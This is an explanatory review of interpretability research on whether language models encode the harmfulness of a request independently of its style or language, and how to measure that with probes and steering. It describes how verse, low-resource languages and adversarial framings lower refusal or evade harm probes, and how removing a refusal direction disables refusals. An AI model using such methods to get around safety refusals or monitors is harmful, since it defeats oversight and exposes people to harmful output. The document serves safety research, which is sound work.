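# Whether language models represent the harmfulness of a request independently of its style

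## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a program that continues text. It uses the words so far to compute which word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Developers turn such a model into a chat assistant by training it further to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones. Whether it refuses depends on a request's wording as well as its content. A model that refuses a request in plain English may answer the same request in Swahili or in verse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports that, across three models and 23 languages, the refusal rate for harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in languages with plenty of training text to 43.9% in low-resource languages, which have very little. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026), the open model Qwen3-14B gave unsafe replies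 to 563 of 1,200 prompts in verse and to 125 of 1,197 in prose.

A model may fail in this way because it did not recognise the request as harmful in its new wording, or because it recognised the harm and answered anyway. The reply alone is not enough to tell which happened, and Aziz and colleagues call the two cases "observationally indistinguishable". Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, makes the same point and adds that they call for different repairs. The model needs a better grasp of the language or the kind of text if it missed the harm, and a stronger link between recognising harm and refusing if it did not.

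In this literature, saying that a model "recognises" harmfulness means only that its internal numbers differ consistently between harmful and harmless requests. The question is whether that difference depends on particular wordings or stays the same when a request is rewritten as a poem or a folktale, or translated into another language.

### How text passes through a transformer

The models in these studies are transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current chat assistants. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) and several other papers study Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token.

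Each layer has two parts. The attention part copies information from one token's vector to another's, which is how the word "bank" can pick up from its neighbours that the sentence is about a river. The other part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Both add their result to the vector they received:

vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

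*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The stream does no computing itself. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, and what a layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

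Here, an activation is the state of that vector at one token and one layer, and its depth is how far through the model that layer is. Attention in these models lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Only the final token's vector can therefore draw on the whole prompt, and many studies take their activations there. In a chat model, the final token usually belongs to the template, a few fixed symbols that follow the user's words and mark where the reply begins. Llorente-Saguer's main analysis instead takes the largest value that each of the vector's numbers reaches anywhere in the prompt.

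### What a probe does

The thousands of numbers in an activation vector need not mean anything individually. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with everything that reads from it and writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions rather than individual numbers. Their working assumption is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that how far an activation extends along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

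A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. To train one, a researcher collects prompts labeled harmful or harmless, runs each through the model, saves the activations at one layer, and fits the probe to predict the labels from them. A linear probe multiplies each activation value by a learned weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. If the probe classifies new prompts correctly, the activations contain information that correlates with the label.

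A probe may find information in a model's activations that the model does not use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this as a main limitation of the method, since a probe finds a correlation between activations and a property, but the model may compute its output from something else. The probe may also have learnt the wrong property. Llorente-Saguer notes that the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a standard collection, all end in a full stop, while the everyday instructions in Alpaca, a common source of harmless prompts, mostly do not. A classifier using only punctuation would separate the two almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation before probing.

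A probe trained on a few hundred prompts, with thousands of numbers for each, can find many such accidental correlations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) identifies the high dimension of activations as a source of spurious correlations. Barez and colleagues recommend fitting the same kind of probe to random labels as a control, and checking how much better it does on the real ones. This detects a probe that is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels, but it would not have detected the problem with the full stops, because they do correlate with the real label.

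### The harmfulness direction and its score

One very simple probe needs only two averages. Take the average activation of many harmful prompts, call it *a*, and the average activation of many harmless ones, *b*. Then

v = (a − b) / ‖a − b‖

The bars stand for length, so v has length 1 and keeps only the direction that leads from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. This is the harmfulness direction. The harmfulness score of a prompt x, with activation h(x), is its projection onto v:

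s(x) = h(x) · v

The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 3,584, with a = (3, 1) and b = (0, −3). The difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and v = (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with activation (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The average harmful prompt scores 2.6 and the average harmless one −2.4, so this prompt looks harmful.

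Each layer has its own v, which depends on the prompts used in the averages. If the harmful prompts were all blunt commands and the harmless ones polite questions, v would point partly from politeness to bluntness. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) uses a refinement called linear discriminant analysis, which gives less weight to directions along which prompts with the same label vary, for instance with length or rhetorical style. In the paper's tests, it did slightly better than the plain difference. It corrects for varied wording within each group, but a difference in wording between the two groups can still affect v.

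The usual measure of how well a score separates harmful prompts from harmless ones is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if three harmful prompts score 5, 3 and 1, and two harmless ones score 2 and 0, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

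AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every Swahili prompt scored three points lower than its English version, the AUROC within Swahili would be the same as within English, but a cut-off chosen on English prompts would miss many harmful Swahili ones. A classifier with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at the cut-offs people need in practice. Llorente-Saguer tested a safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a cut-off that flagged 1% of harmless ones.

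### Removing and adding a direction

A probe only reads. To learn whether a direction has any effect on what the model does, researchers change the activations while the model is running. Removing v means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it:

h becomes h − (h · v) v

In the example above, (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6), which scores zero. The component at right angles to v doesn't change. Adding the direction means replacing h with h + λv, where λ sets how much of v is added.

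In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of removing and adding a direction in the activations of 13 open chat models. They took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the template tokens after the user's words, and chose the layer and token where it had the most effect on refusal. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

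Arditi and colleagues named this the refusal direction. It is calculated the same way as the harmfulness direction, but "harmfulness direction" describes how a researcher constructs the vector, while "refusal direction" describes its effect on the model's behaviour. One vector can be both, as is the direction that Aziz and colleagues use, since removing it also reduces refusal.

There is also more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of refusals and found them geometrically distinct, although steering a model along them had much the same effect. Interventions of this kind can provide evidence that a direction influences behaviour, which a probe cannot. An intervention that changes nothing is weaker evidence because, as Barez and colleagues note, the model may hold the same information in another form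 and behave as before.

### Language, style, genre and framing

The surface form of a request is its words, grammar, format and language, as opposed to what it asks for. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) makes nearly the same distinction between content, which is what a text conveys, and style, which is how the text conveys it. Its example is the couplet in *Macbeth* about something wicked on its way. The couplet's content is a forecast of evil, and its style is the rhyme, the rhythm and the old variety of English.

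Experiments on harmful requests vary the surface form of a request by changing its language, style, genre or framing. Translation into another language replaces nearly every word, but a direct instruction remains direct. Style is the manner of wording, such as formal, archaic or indirect. Genre is the kind of text, such as a poem, a folktale or an instruction. Troiano and colleagues place genre within their hierarchy of styles, but the two are worth separating because a folktale can be in plain modern prose and an instruction can be in archaic English. Framing is the situation the text sets up around the request: who is speaking, to whom and why. A new genre tends to bring a new framing, since a story has a narrator and characters, while an instruction has only a user.

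It is hard to change the form of a request and nothing else. Troiano and colleagues report that systems for rewriting text in a new style generally keep the meaning only when they change the style very little. In *Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets*, Schoch, Du and Ji (2021) suggest one reason is that in some styles the same words carry both the style and the content. They also found that the word overlap between lines of Shakespeare and their modern equivalents was about 8%, compared with 91% for Wikipedia sentences before and after editors removed biased wording. When the overlap is as low as 8%, someone has to judge whether the meaning survived.

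Rewriting a request in a different style can change what it asks for. A request for a bread recipe may lose the oven temperature when it is rewritten as a poem, and in a story it may become a request for a scene in a bakery. Translation can also lose meaning. Balani and Panda translated their prompts by machine and then back into English, and on a 100-point scale of similarity to the original, the Spanish prompts scored 76.6 and the Amharic ones 55.5. A lower harmfulness score after a rewrite could therefore mean that the model's signal depends on form, or that the new version asks for something vaguer or less harmful.

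### The hypothesis

The idea that models might represent harmfulness separately from wording has two sources. Work from 2019 reported that earlier transformers encode syntax in early layers and meaning in later ones. Later studies found that multilingual models process different languages in a partly shared space of meaning. Mohammad and Bayazıt apply the idea about layers to harm, proposing that "surface form appears early, while pragmatic intent consolidates later", where pragmatic intent is what the writer is trying to achieve.

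The hypothesis concerns a harmful request and a harmless one, each written in the same set of surface forms. At early layers, the harmfulness score should vary a good deal with the form. At deeper layers, that variation should be smaller relative to the difference in score between the two requests.

The hypothesis can be true even if the model keeps track of a request's form. The model could hardly reply in Swahili if its later layers kept no trace of the prompt's language, and the residual stream has room for information about both form and harmfulness. The claim concerns one direction among thousands. It also requires more than a score that rises with depth. Mohammad and Bayazıt found such a rise for harmful prompts and report that it holds up under paraphrase, but the score could rise steeply for prose and only a little for verse. Even if the hypothesis is right about recognition, safety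 training might still have tied refusal to the wordings in its examples instead of to the shared signal.

Researchers interpret the existing evidence in three ways. Aziz and colleagues hold that models usually detect harm in low-resource languages but fail to act on it. Balani and Panda reply that the probes behind this conclusion can rely on surface cues, and that much of the apparent signal in low-resource languages disappears once the harmless prompts are worded like the harmful ones. The third view is that recognition and refusal are separate signals inside the model, and either can be present without the other. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, credits this view to 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues.

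## What independence from style would mean and how to measure it

Suppose a researcher computes a harmfulness direction from requests in plain prose and uses it to score requests in verse. The claim that the model represents harm independently of style could then mean any of three things, which this section calls grades:

1. Ranking: harmful poems still tend to score above harmless poems. AUROC within verse measures this.
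2. Threshold: a cut-off chosen on prose still catches most harmful poems and flags few harmless ones.
3. Use: the model's later layers respond to the signal in the same way in both styles, so a prompt with a given score is as likely to produce a refusal in verse as in prose.

If a threshold separates harmful poems from harmless ones well, the scores must also rank them well. Suppose it catches a share c of the harmful poems and flags a share f of the harmless ones. Then a random harmful poem scores above it and a random harmless poem below it with probability c(1 − f), so the AUROC is at least c(1 − f). With 90% caught and 5% flagged, that is 0.855. A high AUROC in verse doesn't guarantee that the threshold works there, since all the scores in verse may have shifted together.

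A probe can perfectly decode a signal that the model does not use. The model may also use the signal the same way in prose and verse but still refuse less often in verse, because harmful poems score lower and fewer of them reach the level that triggers refusal. Aziz and colleagues offer a similar explanation for low-resource languages, where they found that scores shift downward.

### A worked example

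Take an invented model in which the scores of each group follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. In prose, harmful prompts average 4 and harmless ones 0, and the researcher sets the threshold at 2. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of √2, so

AUROC = Φ((harmful mean − harmless mean) / √2)

share of harmful prompts caught = Φ(harmful mean − threshold)

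where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The table applies the prose direction and the prose threshold to verse and to a third style, say archaic English.

| Style | Harmful mean | Harmless mean | AUROC | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 4 | 0 | 0.998 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Verse | 1.5 | −2.5 | 0.998 | 30.9% | under 0.001% |
| Archaic English | 1.5 | 1 | 0.64 | 30.9% | 15.9% |

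Verse passes the ranking grade but fails the threshold grade, because both its averages are 2.5 lower than those for prose, the reference style. Lowering the threshold to −0.5 would give verse the same results as prose. Archaic English fails both grades. Its AUROC of 0.64 is better than chance, but even the best threshold, 1.25, would catch only 60% of harmful prompts and flag 40% of harmless ones. The table can't show whether any style passes the use grade, because it has no data on what the model does with the scores.

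The detection rate is the same in verse and in archaic English, but the failure in verse needs only a new threshold, while in archaic English most of the signal is gone. AUROC within each style distinguishes the two cases, but it would not show the failure in verse at all. A single test with equal numbers of prose and verse prompts would give an AUROC of about 0.96, which would show neither that the ranking in verse is perfect nor that the threshold is useless there.

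In real models, too, a direction can rank most harmful requests above similar harmless ones while its threshold flags most of the harmless ones. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, computed harmfulness directions for five open models from harmful prompts and unrelated benign ones, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful prompts. Schwarz then applied the same directions and thresholds to 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one harmless request on the same topic and with similar phrasing. The harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, but the thresholds flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests.

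The AUROC over all 70 pairs was between 0.70 and 0.86, down from at least 0.996 on the original kind of data. It was lower than the share of correctly ordered pairs because it also compares requests across topics, and a harmless request on an alarming topic can score higher than a harmful one on a milder topic. New thresholds chosen on matched pairs still gave an average error of 23% to 33%, with misses and false alarms weighted equally. This experiment changed the content of the harmless prompts, not their style, but it shows why a test of style should report more than the share of correctly ordered pairs.

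### Testing whether the model uses the signal

Only an intervention can test the use grade. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show that a probe for whether a statement is true can rely on largely different features from the ones the model uses to answer. They split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer depended on them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

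A researcher can compare two styles by adding the same direction to prompts in each and measuring how much refusal rises. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, did this across languages with a refusal direction computed from English. Without the direction, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct complied with 24% of harmful prompts in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. With it, the model complied with 1%, 41% and 43%. Compliance therefore fell by about 96% in Belarusian, but only about 53% in the other two languages.

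This could mean that the model's later layers use the signal less in Bashkir and Tajik, or that prompts in those languages start from lower scores, so the same push leaves more of them short of refusal even if the later layers treat all three languages alike. A better test would plot the refusal rate against the score separately for each language or style. If the curves coincide and only the prompts' positions along them differ, the use grade holds and the threshold grade fails. If prompts with equal scores have different refusal rates, the model is either using the signal differently or also relying on something else.

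Another option is activation patching, which *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes as overwriting activations from one prompt with those from a run on another. One could take a harmful request written in verse, change its activation only along the harmfulness direction so that its score matches that of the prose version, and then check whether the model refuses the verse as often as the prose.

### Where in the prompt to measure

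Before scoring a prompt, a researcher has to reduce its many token vectors to one. In four small instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer compared max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each dimension across the prompt, with last-token extraction, which keeps only the final vector. At the same layer and on the same formatted prompts, the two methods gave harm directions about 73 degrees apart (a cosine of about 0.3).

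Both directions had a mean AUROC of 0.99 on activations extracted by the method used to fit them. When Llorente-Saguer tested each direction on activations from the other method, the means were still 0.98 and 0.94. Removing the last-token direction and fitting a new one lowered the AUROC by 0.19 to 0.40 under last-token extraction, but changed it by at most 0.02 under max-pooling. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the direction a probe finds is specific to the extraction method and may not be the feature the model computes with. A large angle between a direction from prose and one from verse would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of style unless both used the same extraction method, and a high AUROC for both would not show that they are the same signal.

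Extracting vectors in the same way from every prompt can still treat two styles differently, because rewriting changes a prompt's length. The poems in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose prompts. Under max-pooling, each extra token can raise any number in the vector, so length alone can shift the score. Truncating long prompts can also confound the comparison, because it removes text. Schwarz kept only the first 64 tokens, and in a separate test of surface changes, two of the changes made every prompt longer than that, so the test could not separate the effect of the new form from the effect of the missing text.

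Last-token extraction can miss harm that is detectable earlier in the prompt. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on the last token of plain harmful and harmless prompts in three open models. The probes caught about 95% of new harmful requests in plain form, but only 64% to 87% of the same requests inside adversarial framings. Widening the probes did not reliably help. Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the 696 missed prompts, and in all 279 the same probe detected harm at the request's tokens.

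Flagging a prompt whenever any token scored high caught every adversarial prompt, but it also flagged every harmless prompt from XSTest, a collection of safe questions that sound dangerous. High token scores by themselves are therefore weak evidence that the model recognised the harm and then lost track of it. Doda also found more convincing evidence, using a statistical model of the whole sequence of activations trained on the same plain prompts. It caught 90% to 95% of the missed prompts and flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 23% to 36% for the last-token probes.

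If a last-token probe gives a harmful poem a low score, evidence of harm may still be present at earlier tokens. The model may still be able to use that evidence, since attention in later layers can copy information from those tokens to the last one. A study that finds the signal missing in some style needs to check more than one token position.

### Where to set the cut-off

Llorente-Saguer fitted harm directions to the same max-pooled activations in two ways. One took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and the other adjusted the direction step by step until it ranked the training prompts as well as possible. Across 12 models, the mean AUROC was 0.975 for the simple difference and 0.982 for the adjusted direction. At a cut-off that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the simple difference detected 70.6% of harmful ones and the adjusted direction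 79.7%. Detection therefore differed by nine percentage points even though the AUROC differed by only 0.007. A change of style could likewise let many more harmful prompts through while barely changing the AUROC.

This happens because AUROC averages over all pairs of prompts, while a strict cut-off depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores. Llorente-Saguer's evaluation set had 750 harmless prompts, so seven or eight of them determined the 1% cut-off. In a test with 100 harmless poems, a single odd poem would determine it. Detection rates at strict cut-offs are therefore worth reporting for each style, but only if the test has enough harmless prompts in that style to make the rates stable.

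In a fair test of the threshold grade, researchers also set the direction, layer, extraction method and cut-off using prose, before anyone looks at the verse. Choosing a new cut-off for verse would only show how well the old direction could work after recalibration.

### Crossing harm with style

The ideal set of prompts contains harmful and harmless requests in every style, which makes four groups if the styles are prose and verse. The harmless requests should resemble the harmful ones in topic and wording, because the choice of harmless prompts can change the result a lot. In Balani and Panda's tests on Swahili, AUROC was 0.991 with unrelated harmless prompts and 0.786 with matched ones. The same person or program should also rewrite both kinds of request, because otherwise traces of the rewriting could reveal which prompts are harmful.

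Four comparisons between the groups then answer different questions:

- Harmful prose against harmless prose shows whether the direction works in the style it came from. In the invented example, the gap between the averages is 4.
- Harmful verse against harmless verse tests the ranking grade. The gap is still 4 in verse, but the same comparison in archaic English gives 0.5.
- Harmless prose against harmless verse shows what the style does to the score when there is no harm to detect. The average falls by 2.5 in verse and rises by 1 in archaic English, which causes false alarms.
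- Harmful prose against harmful verse shows how far harmful requests move towards or below the old threshold. The average falls by 2.5 in both new styles.

Distinguishing the effect of verse from that of archaic English requires comparing harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. If both groups' scores shift equally, the style has added a constant, and moving the threshold will correct for it. If they shift by different amounts, the style has changed the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, which statisticians call an interaction. In archaic English, the gap changes by −3.5. Adding the harmfulness direction to all four groups and measuring refusal would extend the design to the use grade.

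Many studies lack some of the groups. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* has harmful prompts in prose and verse but no harmless ones in either, so its data can't show whether verse affects harmful requests in particular or all requests alike.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows how training a probe on only two groups can mislead. It studies a related question, whether a model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use. Earlier probes were trained on test questions in a rigid benchmark format and ordinary requests in free form. When Devbunova rewrote ordinary requests in the benchmark format, a probe trained this way labelled 94.5% of them as tests. A probe trained on all four combinations of purpose and format mislabelled only 7.2%. The activations therefore contained a signal that the usual training had confused with format. Even this design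 was not perfectly crossed, because the free-form "tests" came from a separate collection of dialogues, which the better probe may partly have learnt to recognise.

A fully crossed set is also hard to write for harmful requests, because not every goal fits every framing, as Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hiding in Plain Text*. They built 6,269 prompts from both harmful and harmless examples by varying the framing around a fixed goal and the goal within a fixed framing. Different goals mostly received different framings, so their set is only partly crossed.

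Translation avoids this problem, and *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) comes close to the full design. They ran 100 harmful prompts, each with a matched benign partner, in English and five Indian languages through Sarvam-30B, an open model built for those languages. In a middle layer, the English harm direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the directions from the Indian languages. The distance between the average harmful and average harmless prompt was 37.4 in English but only 22 to 25 in the other languages, so a threshold chosen in English could still fail in them.

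Kompella and Mahajan's evidence on the use grade is mixed. Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of 128 specialised sub-networks, or experts, at nearly every layer. They listed the ten experts at each layer whose use correlated most with harm. The overlap between the English list and those for the Indian languages, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.43 in the middle layer to 0.03 in the last, which is about what chance would give. This suggests that different parts of the model handle the shared signal in different languages, but it is only a correlation. When they added the harm direction at every step of the reply, the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts in Indian languages that it had previously answered, against about 13% for a random direction of the same size. The later layers can therefore act on the signal in those languages, though perhaps not in quite the same way as in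 English.

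## Shared meaning across languages, the finding behind the hypothesis

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed that models trained on many languages mostly convert their inputs into a common form, work on that, and turn the result back into words at the end. The alternative is that they process each language in its own part of the activation space. The hypothesis takes its name from a neuroscience theory that a central region of the brain combines information from regions that specialise in sight, hearing and other senses.

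The hypothesis does not require a sentence and its translation to have identical activations. It says that a sentence lies closer to its translation than to an unrelated sentence in the other language:

sim(English sentence, its Chinese translation) > sim(English sentence, unrelated Chinese sentence)

Here sim is the cosine similarity of the two activations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

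### Testing for a semantic hub

Wu and colleagues ran 5,260 professionally translated English–Chinese sentence pairs through four models and recorded the last token's activations at every layer. Llama-2 and Llama-3 were trained mainly on English text, Baichuan-2 mainly on Chinese, and BLOOM on a more even mixture. Translations had very similar activations, but unrelated sentences can too if a model crowds all its activations into a small region, as one appeared to do in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026), a study of Finnish–English models. Wu and colleagues therefore subtracted the average similarity of mismatched pairs at each layer. Translations were still more alike than this baseline, most clearly in the middle layers, and BLOOM followed the same trend.

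They then used the logit lens, which applies the step that turns the final layer's vector into next-token probabilities to earlier layers. This shows which words an intermediate vector is closest to. They gave Llama-3 the openings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages and compared the probability of the next Chinese token with that of its English translation. In the early layers, neither token was more probable than chance. After layer 17, the English token was more probable than the Chinese one until layer 31 of 32.

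The pattern reversed when Baichuan-2 processed English text, with its middle layers closest to Chinese words. BLOOM's middle layers had no clearly dominant language. A shared space does not need English at its centre, but it tends to lie near the words of whichever language dominates the training data.

Similar activations could still be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Wu and colleagues took the difference between Llama-3's activations for "Good" and "Bad" and added it at an intermediate layer while the model continued Spanish and Chinese texts. The difference between the English words changed the sentiment of the continuations about as well as the difference between their Spanish or Chinese equivalents, with little loss of fluency. The later layers therefore respond to a sentiment direction taken from another language.

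The same paper extends the hypothesis to arithmetic, computer code, images and sound. One of its controls also matters for style, because sharing words can be enough to make a model represent two texts similarly. Wu and colleagues compared sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a formal notation for who did what to whom, then swapped the two names in the notation, which changes the meaning but keeps every word. The sentences' representations were still closer to those of the correct notation than to those of the swapped one, except in BLOOM, which did little better than chance.

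### How activations enter and leave the shared space

Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, looked for the parts of a model that bring languages together. They first measured whether sentences have the same neighbours in two languages. For each English sentence, they found the k other English sentences with the nearest activations, a set called E. They did the same for its translation among the other translations, which gives a set T. The score for that sentence is

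overlap = (number of sentences in both E and T) / k

If three of the five neighbours are shared (k = 5), the overlap is 0.6. The average overlap between English and each of Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian peaked in the middle layers.

This measure looks for neighbours only within a language, so shifting every Japanese activation by the same amount would not change the result. It can show that a model arranges meanings similarly in two languages, but not that a threshold chosen in one would work in the other. Tezuka and Inoue found that Japanese and Korean activations never fully merged with English ones, even in the middle layers, while Dutch and Italian activations stayed close to English ones throughout.

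Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Tezuka and Inoue scored neurons by how far this contribution moved an activation towards a target. In layers 1 to 20, the target was the average activation of English sentences and their translations, which represented the shared space. In layers 21 to 32, it was the average activation for the text's language. They called the highest-scoring neurons transfer neurons. The transfer neurons that moved activations into the shared space were common in the first and middle layers, and the ones that moved activations out of it were mostly in the final layer.

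Switching off 1,000 of the inward neurons, 0.2% of the total, sharply reduced the advantage of translations over unrelated sentences. Switching off 1,000 random neurons in the same layers had almost no effect. Tezuka and Inoue also tested factual questions, scoring answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct one. On questions where Llama-3 had originally scored above 0.5, switching off the inward neurons lowered the average score by 0.49 in Italian, 0.41 in Dutch, 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean. Switching off random neurons lowered it by at most 0.04.

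These results do not fully fit the hypothesis. Dutch and Italian kept part of their translation advantage when the neurons were turned off, yet their answers worsened the most. Korean lost more of the advantage, but its answers barely changed. The neurons clearly matter for answering questions, but losing the shared space may not be the only reason the answers got worse.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give more detailed evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. They approximated its MLPs with 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how the model gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. Some represented smallness and others the request for an opposite, while separate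 features represented the language.

Lindsey and colleagues could change each of these parts without disturbing the others. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language each time, although they had to set the new features to six times their usual strength. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The shared features still fed more directly into English words than into words in other languages. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes.

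They also measured what share of the features active in either a paragraph or its translation were active in both. This overlap was high in the middle layers and low in the earliest and latest layers. It was larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary results that the overlap between English and French grows with the length of the text, and that the last sentences of paragraphs overlap more than the first. The researchers think the model builds up a fuller representation as it reads. The model might therefore represent a long poem more fully than a short prose request because of its length, separately from any effect of style.

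### A rise and a fall, not a steady climb

*Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* (2026) summarises the usual account by then, which was that models share much of their computation across languages in the middle layers and keep language-specific structure in the early and late layers. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both tendencies. They translated a set of requests into several languages and grouped the activations first by request and then by language. For each grouping they computed a silhouette score, which is high when activations lie close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups.

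In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score for grouping by request rose towards the middle layers and then fell, while the score for grouping by language fell and then rose. Yang and colleagues called the layer where the request score exceeded the language score by the most the "semantic bottleneck". Across seven models, this layer ranged from layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (44% of the way through) to layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (68%). Changing the translation software made no meaningful difference.

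Representations are most alike across languages in the middle layers, probably because early layers have to assemble meanings from tokens that differ between languages, and the last layers have to choose a word in a particular language. If harmfulness behaves like other aspects of meaning, the effect of surface form on the harmfulness score should shrink towards the middle layers and grow again near the output. A probe at the final layer could then find a signal that depends heavily on wording even if the middle layers had represented the harm the same way across different wordings.

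The hump varies in shape and position. In *Alignment without Transfer* (2026), the similarity between languages kept rising towards the later layers and fell only at the last one. How early the languages aligned also depended on the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. The alignment score for English and German first reached 0.90 at layer 13 with a tokenizer built for 419 languages, and at layer 10 with one built for two.

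*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) reports a different pattern. In three models, the concepts that translations shared and that a labelling model classed as semantic were most prominent in the early layers and declined towards the middle. Much of the sharing involved unlabelled concepts, so this pattern may not hold for shared meaning as a whole. Most of the evidence favours a peak in the middle layers, but a study of harmfulness needs to find which layers share meaning across languages in each model it uses.

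### Does the finding extend to style?

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) provides the best evidence that models might also represent shared meaning across paraphrases in one language. The paper compared about 2,000 short English sentences with English paraphrases in DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. One pair was "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care". Sentences and their paraphrases had dissimilar activations in the early layers and similar ones in the central layers, and the similarity stayed high until the very last layer. In the smaller Gemma3-12b, the similarity peaked earlier and then dipped.

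For each sentence, Acevedo and colleagues also averaged the activations of its translations in six other languages. When they removed the direction of this average from the activations of the English sentence and its paraphrase, the two became much less similar, mainly in the central layers. Removing the average for an unrelated sentence had a smaller effect. The similarity between a sentence and its English paraphrase therefore comes partly from something the sentence also shares with its translations. One would expect this if the model represents meaning in a form that survives both translation and rewording.

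The Finnish–English models shared activations in the same middle layers whether or not their training data included translated pairs, so a model may not need matched examples to represent two forms of the same content similarly. This matters for extending the finding to style, because models see many translations in training but probably far fewer poems with a prose equivalent.

Changes of form also differ in how much they disturb the activations. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Converting a sentence from one script to the other changes every token but leaves the words and meaning intact. Karne measured the overlap of active features in five Gemma models, on 30 sets of sentences:

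| What differs between the two sentences | Average feature overlap |
|---|---|
| Script only | 0.58 |
| Wording only | 0.54 |
| Script and wording | 0.47 |
| Script and meaning | 0.28 |
| Language and meaning | 0.19 |

Rewording a sentence changed its features slightly more than writing it in a completely different script. The overlap in features for the same sentence in two scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. When both script and wording changed, the overlap stayed between 0.47 and 0.49 across model sizes. The overlap for unrelated sentences fell from 0.42 to 0.21, so the gap between sentences with the same meaning and unrelated ones grew from about 0.06 to about 0.27.

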